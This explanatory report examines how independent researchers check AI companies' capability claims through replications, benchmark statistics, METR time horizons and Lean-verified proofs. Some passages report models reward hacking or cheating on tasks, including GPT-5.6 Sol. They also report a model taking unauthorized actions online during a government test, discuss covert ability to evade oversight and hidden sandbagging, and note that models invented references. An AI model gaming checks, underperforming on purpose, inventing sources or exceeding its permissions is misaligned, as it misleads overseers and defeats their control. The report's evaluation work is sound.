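# Independent Researchers as Verifiers of AI Developers' Capability Claims

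## Capability claims and the people who check them

A capability claim is a statement by an AI company about what one of its models can or cannot do, or how fast its models are improving. The most important claims come from frontier developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. These companies rely mostly on self-assessment, in which their own staff choose the tests, run them and interpret the results. Governments, customers and investors act on the conclusions, often without being able to repeat the work. An external evaluator is a person or organization outside the company that tests its models or reviews its evidence.

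### How a company arrives at a claim

Once a company has trained a model, its staff test it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems and grading rules, and on longer tasks that specialists write and grade. The results depend partly on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, computing time or further training to get the model to perform as well as it can. The company may then use the model internally for weeks or months, and some models are never released.

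Some model releases come with a system card, in which the developer reports its tests and safeguards. A few companies also write risk reports, in which they argue from evidence how dangerous their models are. Anthropic said in its February 2026 risk report that it publishes a system card with every release and expects to publish a risk report every three to six months.

Capability claims sometimes reach the public before the evidence does. On March 26, 2026, Fortune reported that a data leak had exposed an unreleased Anthropic model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*). Anthropic confirmed that some customers were already trying the model and called it the most capable it had built. It published the test results twelve days later in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview.

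### Four kinds of claim

One clear success can settle a claim that a model can do something. If a model finds a flaw in a web browser, for example, the browser's engineers can examine the flaw without access to the model. But they can't tell from the flaw alone how many attempts failed first or how much a human helped, so checking a claim that the model works reliably or unaided also requires a record of the runs. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic credited the two with the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released. Checking that claim also requires the older models' results.

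A single success refutes the claim that a model cannot do something, but no number of failures quite proves it. Much of the argument about misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) depends on the claim that its models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", which roughly means that Anthropic doubts they could get around its oversight unnoticed. To support such a claim, testers have to show that the model had a fair chance to succeed, with good prompts and enough computing time, and that it was not holding back. An outsider who sees only the failures cannot tell whether the model or the test was weak. Sometimes the developer cannot make such a claim at all. OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees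 AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

**"It scores N%."** Anthropic's internal test, CoBench, contains 449 real problems from its own research. *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that an unreleased model Anthropic calls Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview. Anthropic estimates that a system able to replace its technical staff would score at least 85%.

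An outsider can check some of this with arithmetic. If graders mark each problem right or wrong, the standard error on a score in this range is about 2.3 percentage points. Model 2's 12.5-point lead over Mythos 5 is far too large to be luck, but the 4.5-point gap between the two Mythos models could easily be due to chance. Nobody can judge whether 85% is the right threshold without seeing the problems.

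To reproduce a score, researchers need an accurate description of the questions, the grading rules, the number of attempts and the amount of computing the model could use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 at first gave a limit of one million tokens for one result. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so a cap on them limits how long it can work. Six days later the company corrected this to an unlimited budget. Anthropic also corrected its card for Mythos 5 (2026), which had described a change to the grading of a benchmark called BenchCAD. The company had run the published tests before making that change. Anyone who had followed the first version of either document would have run a different test from Anthropic's.

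In August 2026, Anthropic judged that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubled pace of progress as a warning line. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company said it had not reached this line but was less sure of that than in earlier reports.

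Testing one model cannot settle such a claim. A checker needs results for a series of models over time, on a scale that stays comparable as they improve, along with figures for computing power and staff. The hardest part is estimating how fast the work would have gone without AI, which nobody observes. The company can survey its researchers, but METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, has found surveys unreliable for this because people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately (METR, 2026). The company can also run an experiment in which some developers work without AI. When METR tried this, a growing number of developers declined to take part because they did not want to give up their AI tools (METR, 2026). AI plausibly helps those developers most, so the measured speed-up is probably too low.

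Estimates remain imprecise even with inside data. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that when METR examined Anthropic's acceleration in the autumn of 2026, its central estimate was a doubling, but its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks.

### Who does the checking

Most academics work with the released model and the published documents, which any customer can get. Researchers call this black-box access because they see only the model's outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. White-box access means seeing and altering the whole model, and academics mostly have it only for downloadable models.

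The publicly available model may also differ from the one described in the claim. Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is for a small number of trusted partners. A university researcher with a Fable 5 account therefore cannot directly test Anthropic's claims about Mythos 5 in those areas without vetted access, which a company grants only to approved people under agreed terms.

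Non-profit evaluators sometimes get access to developers' internal information. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in trial risk assessments, and it uses free tokens from these companies but takes no money from them. Its access varies greatly between engagements. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published about two weeks later, a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees.

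Apollo Research, another evaluator, focuses on whether models deceive the people who use and oversee them, and has tested some models before release. Epoch AI works largely from public information. It runs benchmarks on released models and combines many scores into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic keeps its own internal version of the index.

Government institutes can get model versions that ordinary customers cannot. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off and internet access deliberately provided. In August 2026 the institute reported that the model had taken a series of unauthorized actions online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges the incident. Rival companies have the skill and computing power to repeat almost any test, but they generally have no more access to an unreleased model than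 other outsiders do, and they have an interest in the result.

Some specialists read the documents closely without being hired to. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz went through all 186 pages of Anthropic's August report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he noted that two of the company's measurements of Model 2 seemed inconsistent. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, it was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, or about a month of progress, yet on CoBench it was far ahead. He guessed that Anthropic had built Model 2 for internal work and had not bothered to give it a full range of general skills, but he had no way to check. He also wrote that his fairly favorable view of the report depended on presuming that the company had not left out the worst.

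### The Kokotajlo and Ball proposal

In October 2024 two writers who had disagreed about California's AI safety bill SB 1047, which the governor had just vetoed, published a plan that both could support. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked on governance and alignment at OpenAI, and Dean Ball was a policy analyst. Their article, the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), has four measures, any of which a government could require or a company could adopt on its own:

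1. When a developer first observes a novel and major capability in a model, it informs the public.
2. Developers publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow. Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's model spec were existing examples.
3. Developers publish their safety cases, which explain why their models will behave as intended or at least will not cause a catastrophe. They may redact sensitive material. No regulator has to approve a safety case; the aim is to let scientists and the public criticize it.
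4. The law protects employees who report violations of the law or extreme risks, with the last version of SB 1047 as the starting point.

The first measure is a form of milestone disclosure, a notice that a model, possibly an unreleased one, has reached a capability level named in advance. The developer would share only that the model had reached that level and could keep the method private. The developer's own safety plan would determine which capabilities count as major. The notice could also go out through the federal AI Safety Institute (since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation). The public would then learn that the capability existed but not which company had it.

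A bare notice gives away no trade secrets, which meets the obvious commercial objection, but it leaves an outsider with very little to check. The developer writes the threshold, runs the test and decides whether the model has passed. Anonymity makes checking harder, because a researcher who does not know whose model it is cannot ask for access to it or compare the notice with what the company has published. The notice is therefore useful mainly as a warning. Anyone who wanted to know whether the warning was justified would need the safety case, the model or an employee willing to talk.

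### Models the public cannot test

The value of such an alarm depends on how far internal models are ahead of public ones. In the AI Futures Project's 2025 essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo guessed that a frontier capability typically exists for about three to nine months before the public hears of it. He offered no data for this figure, and he expected companies to keep their most important systems secret for longer. The essay argues that secrecy would leave too few people to catch mistakes or restrain those in charge.

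Model 2 is a documented case, though a milder one than he had in mind. Anthropic described it in the August 2026 risk report as a noticeable improvement on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, but a smaller step than from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Staff were using it heavily for coding, work by AI agents and generating data. The company had no plans to release it, and told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release. The report came out on August 14 but described the situation on July 15, so the model had existed for at least a month before the public learned of it.

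In effect, Anthropic roughly followed the first measure in the 2024 proposal, and it also attached its name and some scores. But every published number about Model 2 comes from Anthropic, and outsiders cannot run the model. Anthropic uses the model to write software and produce training data, so it may influence later models that the public does use.

Leaving out internal models can also change conclusions about progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that, based on public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. He thinks the internal models rule this out. Including them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

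Anthropic could have told the public less about Model 2, or nothing. It could also have published the CoBench problems, or let a few hundred academics use the model under supervision. With each choice, outsiders could check some claims but would have to take others on trust. What must be public for an outsider to check a claim?

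## Re-running a developer's tests on a released model

The most direct way to check a score is to give the same test to the same model. Outsiders can try this once the developer has published a claim and has put the model on sale or online for download. A replication has five steps:

1. The researcher pins down the claim: which model took which test, under what conditions, and what it scored. Announcements often leave out the conditions, such as how many attempts the model had at each question.
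2. The researcher gets the same version of the model. A company may change a model between announcing it and selling it, and one name can cover several settings for how long the model reasons before it answers.
3. The researcher gets the same questions and grading rules. Test makers often keep questions secret so that no developer can train a model on the answers, and then few others can run the test.
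4. The researcher gives the model the same tools and computing budget. This includes the scaffold, the software that passes tasks to the model, runs the tools it calls and controls how much of its earlier work it can still see. Developers often use private ones.
5. The researcher runs enough questions to rule out luck, and compares the results.

A model can also lose marks for reasons unrelated to its ability. In July 2025 Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4 on 48 of the hardest problems in the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark. Network errors and timeouts affected eight of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that these were scored anyway, usually as zero. Grok 4 solved one problem, for a score of 2%. If it had also solved the eight affected problems, it would have scored 19%.

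Secret questions also limit where a tester can run a model. For data security, Epoch ran the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 on another company's servers. Errors there were so common that Epoch tested it on only a random sample of 100 problems, which made the score less precise.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath consists of several hundred original problems, and a typical one takes a specialist hours. Epoch developed it with funding from OpenAI, which can see part of it. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, which was not yet on sale, had solved about 25% of the problems. OpenAI released o3 the following April. Epoch published its own results on April 18, in which o3 solved about 10%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reported that the model had done worse than OpenAI originally stated.

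The standard error of a model's score helps in judging whether this result could be due to chance. If the model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n). Epoch used 290 problems and thought OpenAI might have used an earlier set of 180.

| | OpenAI's result | Epoch AI's result |
|---|---|---|
| Score | about 25% | about 10% |
| Questions | 180 | 290 |
| Correct answers implied | 45 | 29 |
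| Standard error | 3.2 points | 1.8 points |

The standard error of the difference is √(3.2² + 1.8²), or about 3.7 points. The 15-point gap is about four standard errors, and chance alone would produce one that large roughly once in 20,000 tries. If OpenAI used the larger set, its standard error was smaller, and chance would be even less likely to produce the gap.

Epoch suggested three other reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, more computing time per question, or different problems. The difference in problems could hardly explain the gap on its own. Even if all 180 older problems were among the later 290, and o3 failed every problem Epoch had added since, its 45 correct answers would still have come to about 16% of the 290. The figure would fall to 12% only if those 45 included all ten problems that Epoch had set aside as public examples.

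A difference in computing time is a more likely explanation for the gap between OpenAI's and Epoch's results. OpenAI's announcement gave two scores for o3, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more, and Epoch's result agrees with the lower one. Epoch's token limit may also have lowered its score. In November 2025 Epoch raised the limit tenfold, to one million tokens per problem, because models were increasingly running out, which implies that it had tested o3 with about 100,000.

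The model had also changed. ARC Prize, a non-profit that had tested o3 before its release, said that the public o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and products, and that every version on sale used less computing power than the one it had tested. BusinessGhana quotes the statement in a reprint of a news report from the time.

Epoch's check therefore showed that customers could not get a model that scored 25% under ordinary conditions. It did not show that OpenAI had misreported its December result, which no outsider could repeat. Separating the effect of the new model from that of the smaller budget would have required running the December version under Epoch's conditions, and only OpenAI had that version.

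A similar gap had already appeared with a smaller model, o3-mini, for which OpenAI reported 32% and Epoch measured 11%. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* (2025) points out that readers who cannot see the problems do not know what a score means. A rise from 30% to 60% could mean that a model has started to reason like a researcher, or only that more of the problems were easy than their writers had thought.

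The test also had many errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes Epoch's June 2026 revision, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems by correcting 135 and removing 12. Such errors probably lowered the scores that OpenAI and Epoch each measured, so they don't explain the gap well. But they do mean that a perfect mathematician would have scored below 100% on the old version.

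### The same test, with different models and settings

ARC Prize had tested both versions of o3 itself, so it could make a cleaner comparison. Its ARC-AGI benchmarks consist of puzzles that are easy for people but hard for AI systems. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that the December 2024 preview scored 75.7% within a $10,000 computing limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing.

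In April 2025, ARC Prize tested the released o3 on puzzles from the same hidden set. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (ARC Prize, 2025) reports that o3 scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. With 100 puzzles, the drop from the earlier 76% to 53% is about three and a half standard errors. At medium, o3 returned 93 answers, and ARC Prize counted the missing seven as wrong. Even if all seven had been right, the released model would have scored 16 points below the earlier result.

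The tester and the questions stayed the same here, so only the model and the computing budget could explain the difference in scores. OpenAI confirmed that both had changed. It also told ARC Prize that it had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but had not trained the released model directly on the benchmark. ARC Prize could show that the released model was weaker than the preview on this test, but not how much each change contributed.

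The high reasoning setting might have come closest to the preview, but it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, 82% of them correct. ARC Prize found that earlier answers were more accurate and that the unfinished puzzles tended to be hard, so 82% was probably much too high an estimate for the full set. The score would be about 30% if every missing answer were wrong and about 93% if every one were right. ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard.

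Settings can matter just as much when the model is the same. On the newer ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in ARC Prize's official setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI then ran it with two different settings, which kept the reasoning between steps and summarized old material instead of cutting it off. The score rose to 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%, so which company was ahead depended on the settings.

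François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted OpenAI's settings because any customer could use them and OpenAI had not built them for the test. He ruled out scaffolds made to solve the benchmark. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal, but found this acceptable if everyone reports the settings and the cost. This standard seems right for claims about what customers can do with a model, but it may not be enough to support a claim that a model cannot do something. An outsider who had seen only the 7.8% result would have badly underestimated GPT-5.6 Sol, and there may be better settings that nobody has tried.

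Readers also need to know who ran a test. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* explains that ARC Prize runs and verifies results on the hidden sets of its first two benchmarks. Other scores on that leaderboard are self-reported, and ARC Prize cannot vouch for them.

### Llama 4 and the best of 27 tries

Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model converts these votes into a score for each model.

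When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, its prominent entry on this leaderboard was an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the model that people could download. As with o3, anyone who checked the ranking using the downloadable model was therefore testing a different version.

Another problem was that LMArena let some companies test many variants privately and publish only the one they preferred. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, recorded random Arena votes between January and March 2025 and tracked unreleased models competing under false names. They counted 27 from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 from Google.

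Picking the highest score inflates it even if all the variants are equally good. Each measured score is the variant's true score plus some luck, since it depends on which visitors happened to vote. The company that publishes the highest of *N* scores is also selecting for good luck. If the luck follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each variant's luck is independent, the expected inflation is:

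- 0.56σ for the best of 2 variants
- 1.54σ for the best of 10
- 2.0σ for the best of 27

A single variant scores more than two standard deviations above its true score about once in 44 tries. With 27 variants, the chance that at least one does is almost half.

To test the effect, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other companies' models ranked between them. The margins of error were about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of roughly 11. With that much error, a company that entered 27 identical models could expect its best one to score about 21 points too high, enough to gain several places.

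Meta's variants presumably differed, which would make choosing the best one partly fair. Suppose the real differences between variants and the luck in their scores each have a standard deviation of 11 points. The winner of 27 would then score about 31 points above the average variant, and half of that lead would be real. More votes after the launch would gradually remove the luck, but people tend to write about rankings on launch day.

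The study could not measure how much Meta gained because its authors never saw the private scores. Its simulated estimates are also inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Most of the authors worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard and had complained to LMArena about how rarely they appeared. But the count of 27 variants and the experiment with identical copies don't depend on the simulation, and they are enough to show that the rules allowed inflated scores. The study recommended that LMArena publish every score, including those of private variants.

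### Practice on the test, and cheating

Contamination means that a model has seen the test questions, or very similar ones, in training. The model can then do well on the test without being equally good at new problems. An outsider who repeats the test will get the same high score, so a successful replication does not rule out contamination.

Singh and colleagues measured how much training on similar material can raise a model's test score. They trained versions of a model with the same training budget but different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test that closely tracks Arena rankings, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. Companies with popular models on the Arena receive much more of this data than others do. The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth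 of it, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received less than a third.

A tester can look for contamination by comparing a model's scores on old and new questions, but this requires a supply of new questions and evidence that they are as hard as the old ones. Keeping questions hidden prevents most contamination but also prevents other testers from using them. FrontierMath had only ten public problems at its main level in April 2025. With ten problems, a score of 25% has a standard error of 14 percentage points, so a university could not have distinguished a model that solves 25% of such problems from one that solves 10%.

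In tests where a model acts on a computer, the model may also get the reward without doing the work, for example by exploiting a fault in the grading program. Researchers call this reward hacking. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR reviewed software tasks that take people more than eight hours and judged that at least 16% of the runs scored as successes were illegitimate. Someone who only repeated the automatic scoring would have counted those runs as successes too. METR had to read the records of what the models did to identify them.

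### METR's time horizons

METR runs its own tests on models from several companies, so it can follow progress without relying on developers' scores. It summarizes each model's results as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model is usually several times faster than the person.

METR first finds out how long people take on each task, mostly by hiring professionals to do it. It then lets a model try each task six times and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

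p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the human time and *b* sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the time horizon. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. For Claude Opus 4.6 the two were about 12 hours and 70 minutes.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. It found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024, and put o3's horizon at about 110 minutes. By November 2026 the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which also reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks.

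METR had needed harder tasks for most of the year. In January 2026, it enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 (METR, 2026). Of these, 31 take people eight hours or more, and only five take 16 hours or more. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours on these tasks are unreliable. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, similarly did not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally, because the test had too few tasks that were hard for the model.

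The following results all come from the 228-task collection. Metavert took the first three from METR's data file. The last three come from the June 2026 report in which METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 5.3 to 60.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours | 8.5 to 55.1 |
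| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | over 270 hours | none given |

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR could not reliably measure its time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives 11.3 hours, but this may understate the ability of a model that could have done some of the tasks honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR produced three estimates and did not consider any of them robust. At the current rate of doubling, the gap between the lowest and highest estimates equals more than a year of progress.

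METR publishes its analysis code and much of its data, so others can check its work without running any models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, published under the pseudonym ErnestScribbler (2026), examines how errors in the human completion times would affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

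The equation shows why the trend is more reliable. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. At the current pace, even a 2.3-fold error would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about four months. A bias that grows with task length would be more serious. It could arise if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

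ErnestScribbler found that another correction, counting people's failed attempts, would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. However, in March METR (2026) estimated that noise in the human times could make its figures for the best models about 30% too high, although it could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questioned METR's assumption that each tenfold increase in the time a human needs for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Across the 228 tasks and 26 models, this was roughly true except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly more difficult. A model's time horizon could therefore rise from 3 to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models had passed the 2-to-30-minute range by 2025, so this mostly affects how to interpret their earlier progress.

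These checks support METR's finding of fast progress much more strongly than they support its figure for any one model. METR does not measure every model, and after its May 2026 update its list still had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

### What a test costs

Some tests are cheap enough for a student to pay for. In April 2025, running all 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles cost about $300 with the released o3 at its medium setting ($2.52 per puzzle), and about $6 with the smaller o4-mini at its low setting. ARC-AGI-3 costs more. According to ARC Prize's leaderboard, testing four leading models of early 2026 cost between $2,200 and $8,900 each, and all four scored below 1%. A research group with a grant could afford a run at that price, but probably not runs of every new model at several settings.

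FrontierMath allows up to one million tokens per problem, so a full run of 290 problems can use up to 290 million tokens. At $10 per million tokens, that would cost up to $2,900. Running the test is cheap compared with creating it, which required mathematicians to write and check hundreds of new problems.

METR's tests take more people to run. One evaluation takes about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks, partly because equipment breaks down and people have to review suspected cheating. Measuring how long the tasks take humans is also labor-intensive. One attempt at each of the 31 longest tasks would take at least 248 hours of skilled work. For some tasks, METR estimates the human time instead of measuring it.

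Few academic groups could keep this up, and the specialist non-profits often rely on the companies they check. OpenAI gave credits to ARC Prize for additional tests of o3, and METR gets free tokens from developers. xAI paid Epoch for the Grok 4 evaluation and provided computing credits, though Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and kept the right to publish whatever it found. Analysing published data costs far less. ErnestScribbler had AI write nearly all the code for the check of METR's trend.

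Replication requires a public claim and a usable model, regardless of the checker's budget. OpenAI published scores for o3 in December 2024, four months before outsiders could pay to use any version of the model. Model 2's CoBench score is also public, but outsiders can't access the model or the benchmark's problems.

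## Checking a claim from what the model produced

When a company claims that its model solved a particular problem, an outsider may be able to check the claim from the solution alone, without access to the model, because some answers are much easier to check than to find.

In the logic problem 3-SAT, checking a solution can be much easier than finding one. The problem starts with a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the task is to make each variable true or false so that every condition holds. With 50 variables there are about a quadrillion combinations to try, but checking a proposed solution only requires reading down the list once.

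Anyone can also check a decoded message by applying the proposed key and seeing whether readable text comes out. A wrong key can produce a sensible message by luck, but only a very short one. If the cipher swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, about 30 letters are usually enough to rule out luck.

If the model has written a program, the checker can run it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green calls this attack extremely easy to verify. It runs in a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, so Anthropic could release the code for anyone to check whether it recovers keys and signs messages with them.

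The other attack is a better way to break a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Green considers such speed-ups harder to check. An attack that cuts the work from 2^120 steps to 2^110, for example, is a thousand times faster but still far too slow for anyone to run, so a checker has to go through the argument for the lower number.

### What a Lean proof settles

Arguments like that can be long, and one gap can ruin them. Lean is a computer language for writing mathematics so precisely that a program can check it. Lean's core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from earlier steps or from a short list of axioms. An outsider who receives a Lean proof has three things to do:

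1. Run the proof through the kernel on their own computer.
2. Print the list of axioms that the proof relies on. Lean lets authors add axioms of their own or skip a step by writing "sorry", and both show up in this list.
3. Read the theorem's formal statement and every definition it uses.

If the kernel accepts the proof and the axioms are the usual ones, the formal statement follows from them. This holds whether a person or a machine wrote the proof, and even if no one understands it.

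Reading the statement still takes an expert, because it may differ from the intended claim. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A formula that relies on this can be true in Lean but false as a mathematician would read it. A theorem can also be true only because nothing meets its conditions. Green warns that Lean proofs are highly sensitive to how people formulate the theorem. Even so, the expert only has to read the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

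A Lean proof, like any single success, does not show how much human help it required, how many attempts failed or what it cost. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of proving a theorem each time it tries. In 20 tries, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. If the company publishes only a successful proof, readers cannot tell this model from one that succeeds every time.

### The Erdős problems

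The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and in 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, began cataloging them on a website. In October 2025, the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that OpenAI's GPT-5 had identified ten problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then announced that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*.

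Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025), Bloom explained that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a paper that solved the problem. Weil deleted his post.

Weil claimed that nobody had solved the problems before, and checking that requires knowledge of the literature. Bloom objected to this claim, not to the mathematics, so a Lean version of all ten proofs would not have exposed the mistake. Bloom could correct it without special access to GPT-5 because the problems and the papers were public.

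Companies and researchers have continued to use the list to measure progress. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, which introduced a benchmark based on these problems, reported 1,217 problems on Bloom's site, 652 of them unsolved. Some of the unsolved ones may also have solutions in papers that nobody has connected with them.

### First Proof

Eleven mathematicians designed the First Proof challenge so that models could not look up the answers. They took ten problems from their own research whose proofs they had not published. They uploaded the proofs in encrypted form, gave everyone a week to attempt the problems, and then released the answers.

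OpenAI posted its First Proof attempts on February 14, 2026. The model that produced them was internal and still in training, so outsiders couldn't run it, but they could read the proofs. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that it at first thought its answer to problem 2 was probably correct, but changed its mind after the organizers' commentary and analysis by other mathematicians. It still thought at least five other answers were very likely correct.

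It was harder to judge how much the model had done by itself, because readers of the proofs could learn about human help only from OpenAI's own account. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts, had asked the model to expand parts of some proofs after experts commented on them, and had picked the best of several attempts for some problems. *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, an essay in the newsletter Silicon Reckoner, objects that such human input was strictly against the rules. OpenAI conceded that its process had been less clean than a properly controlled evaluation.

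For a second batch of ten problems, the organizers ran all the tests themselves and recruited 30 mathematicians to help grade the answers. Only OpenAI and three academic groups agreed to the stricter rules, Scientific American reported. Because the organizers controlled the runs, they could now see how much help a model got, which they could not have determined from the answers alone.

The graders also found faults that a check of the logic would have missed. According to Nature, the models invented references even when told to check them. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, was surprised by how rarely the models cited earlier work. On problem 2 of this batch, several models had adapted a human solution to a similar problem. The problems no model solved tended to be further from the literature. A correct proof is therefore weaker evidence of originality than it may appear, and someone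 who knows the field has to judge how much of it is new.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Larger claims followed in October 2026. On October 6, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate solutions to hard problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof came with a Lean version. On October 26, OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which researchers had based many results about the difficulty of other problems.

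The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT. Trying every combination of values for *n* variables takes about 2^n steps, and cleverer methods reduce the exponent. The hypothesis was that they can reduce it only by a constant factor, so for some fixed number δ above zero, every method needs at least 2^(δn) steps on the hardest formulas. Refuting it requires a method that takes 2^o(n) steps, meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than *n*.

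Running the program would not have settled this claim, because the hypothesis concerns running time as *n* grows without limit. A method can be faster in that sense and still be slower on every formula anyone will ever try. OpenAI therefore had to prove a bound on the running time, and it published a machine-checked Lean proof.

The formal statement has to define what a computer is and what counts as one step, and it is easy to get these definitions wrong. If the definition let a computer multiply numbers of any length in one step, the theorem could be true without applying to real machines. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Those proofs are good evidence that the result holds in the ordinary sense, because the researchers worked from the usual statement of the hypothesis and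 did not depend on OpenAI's formal version.

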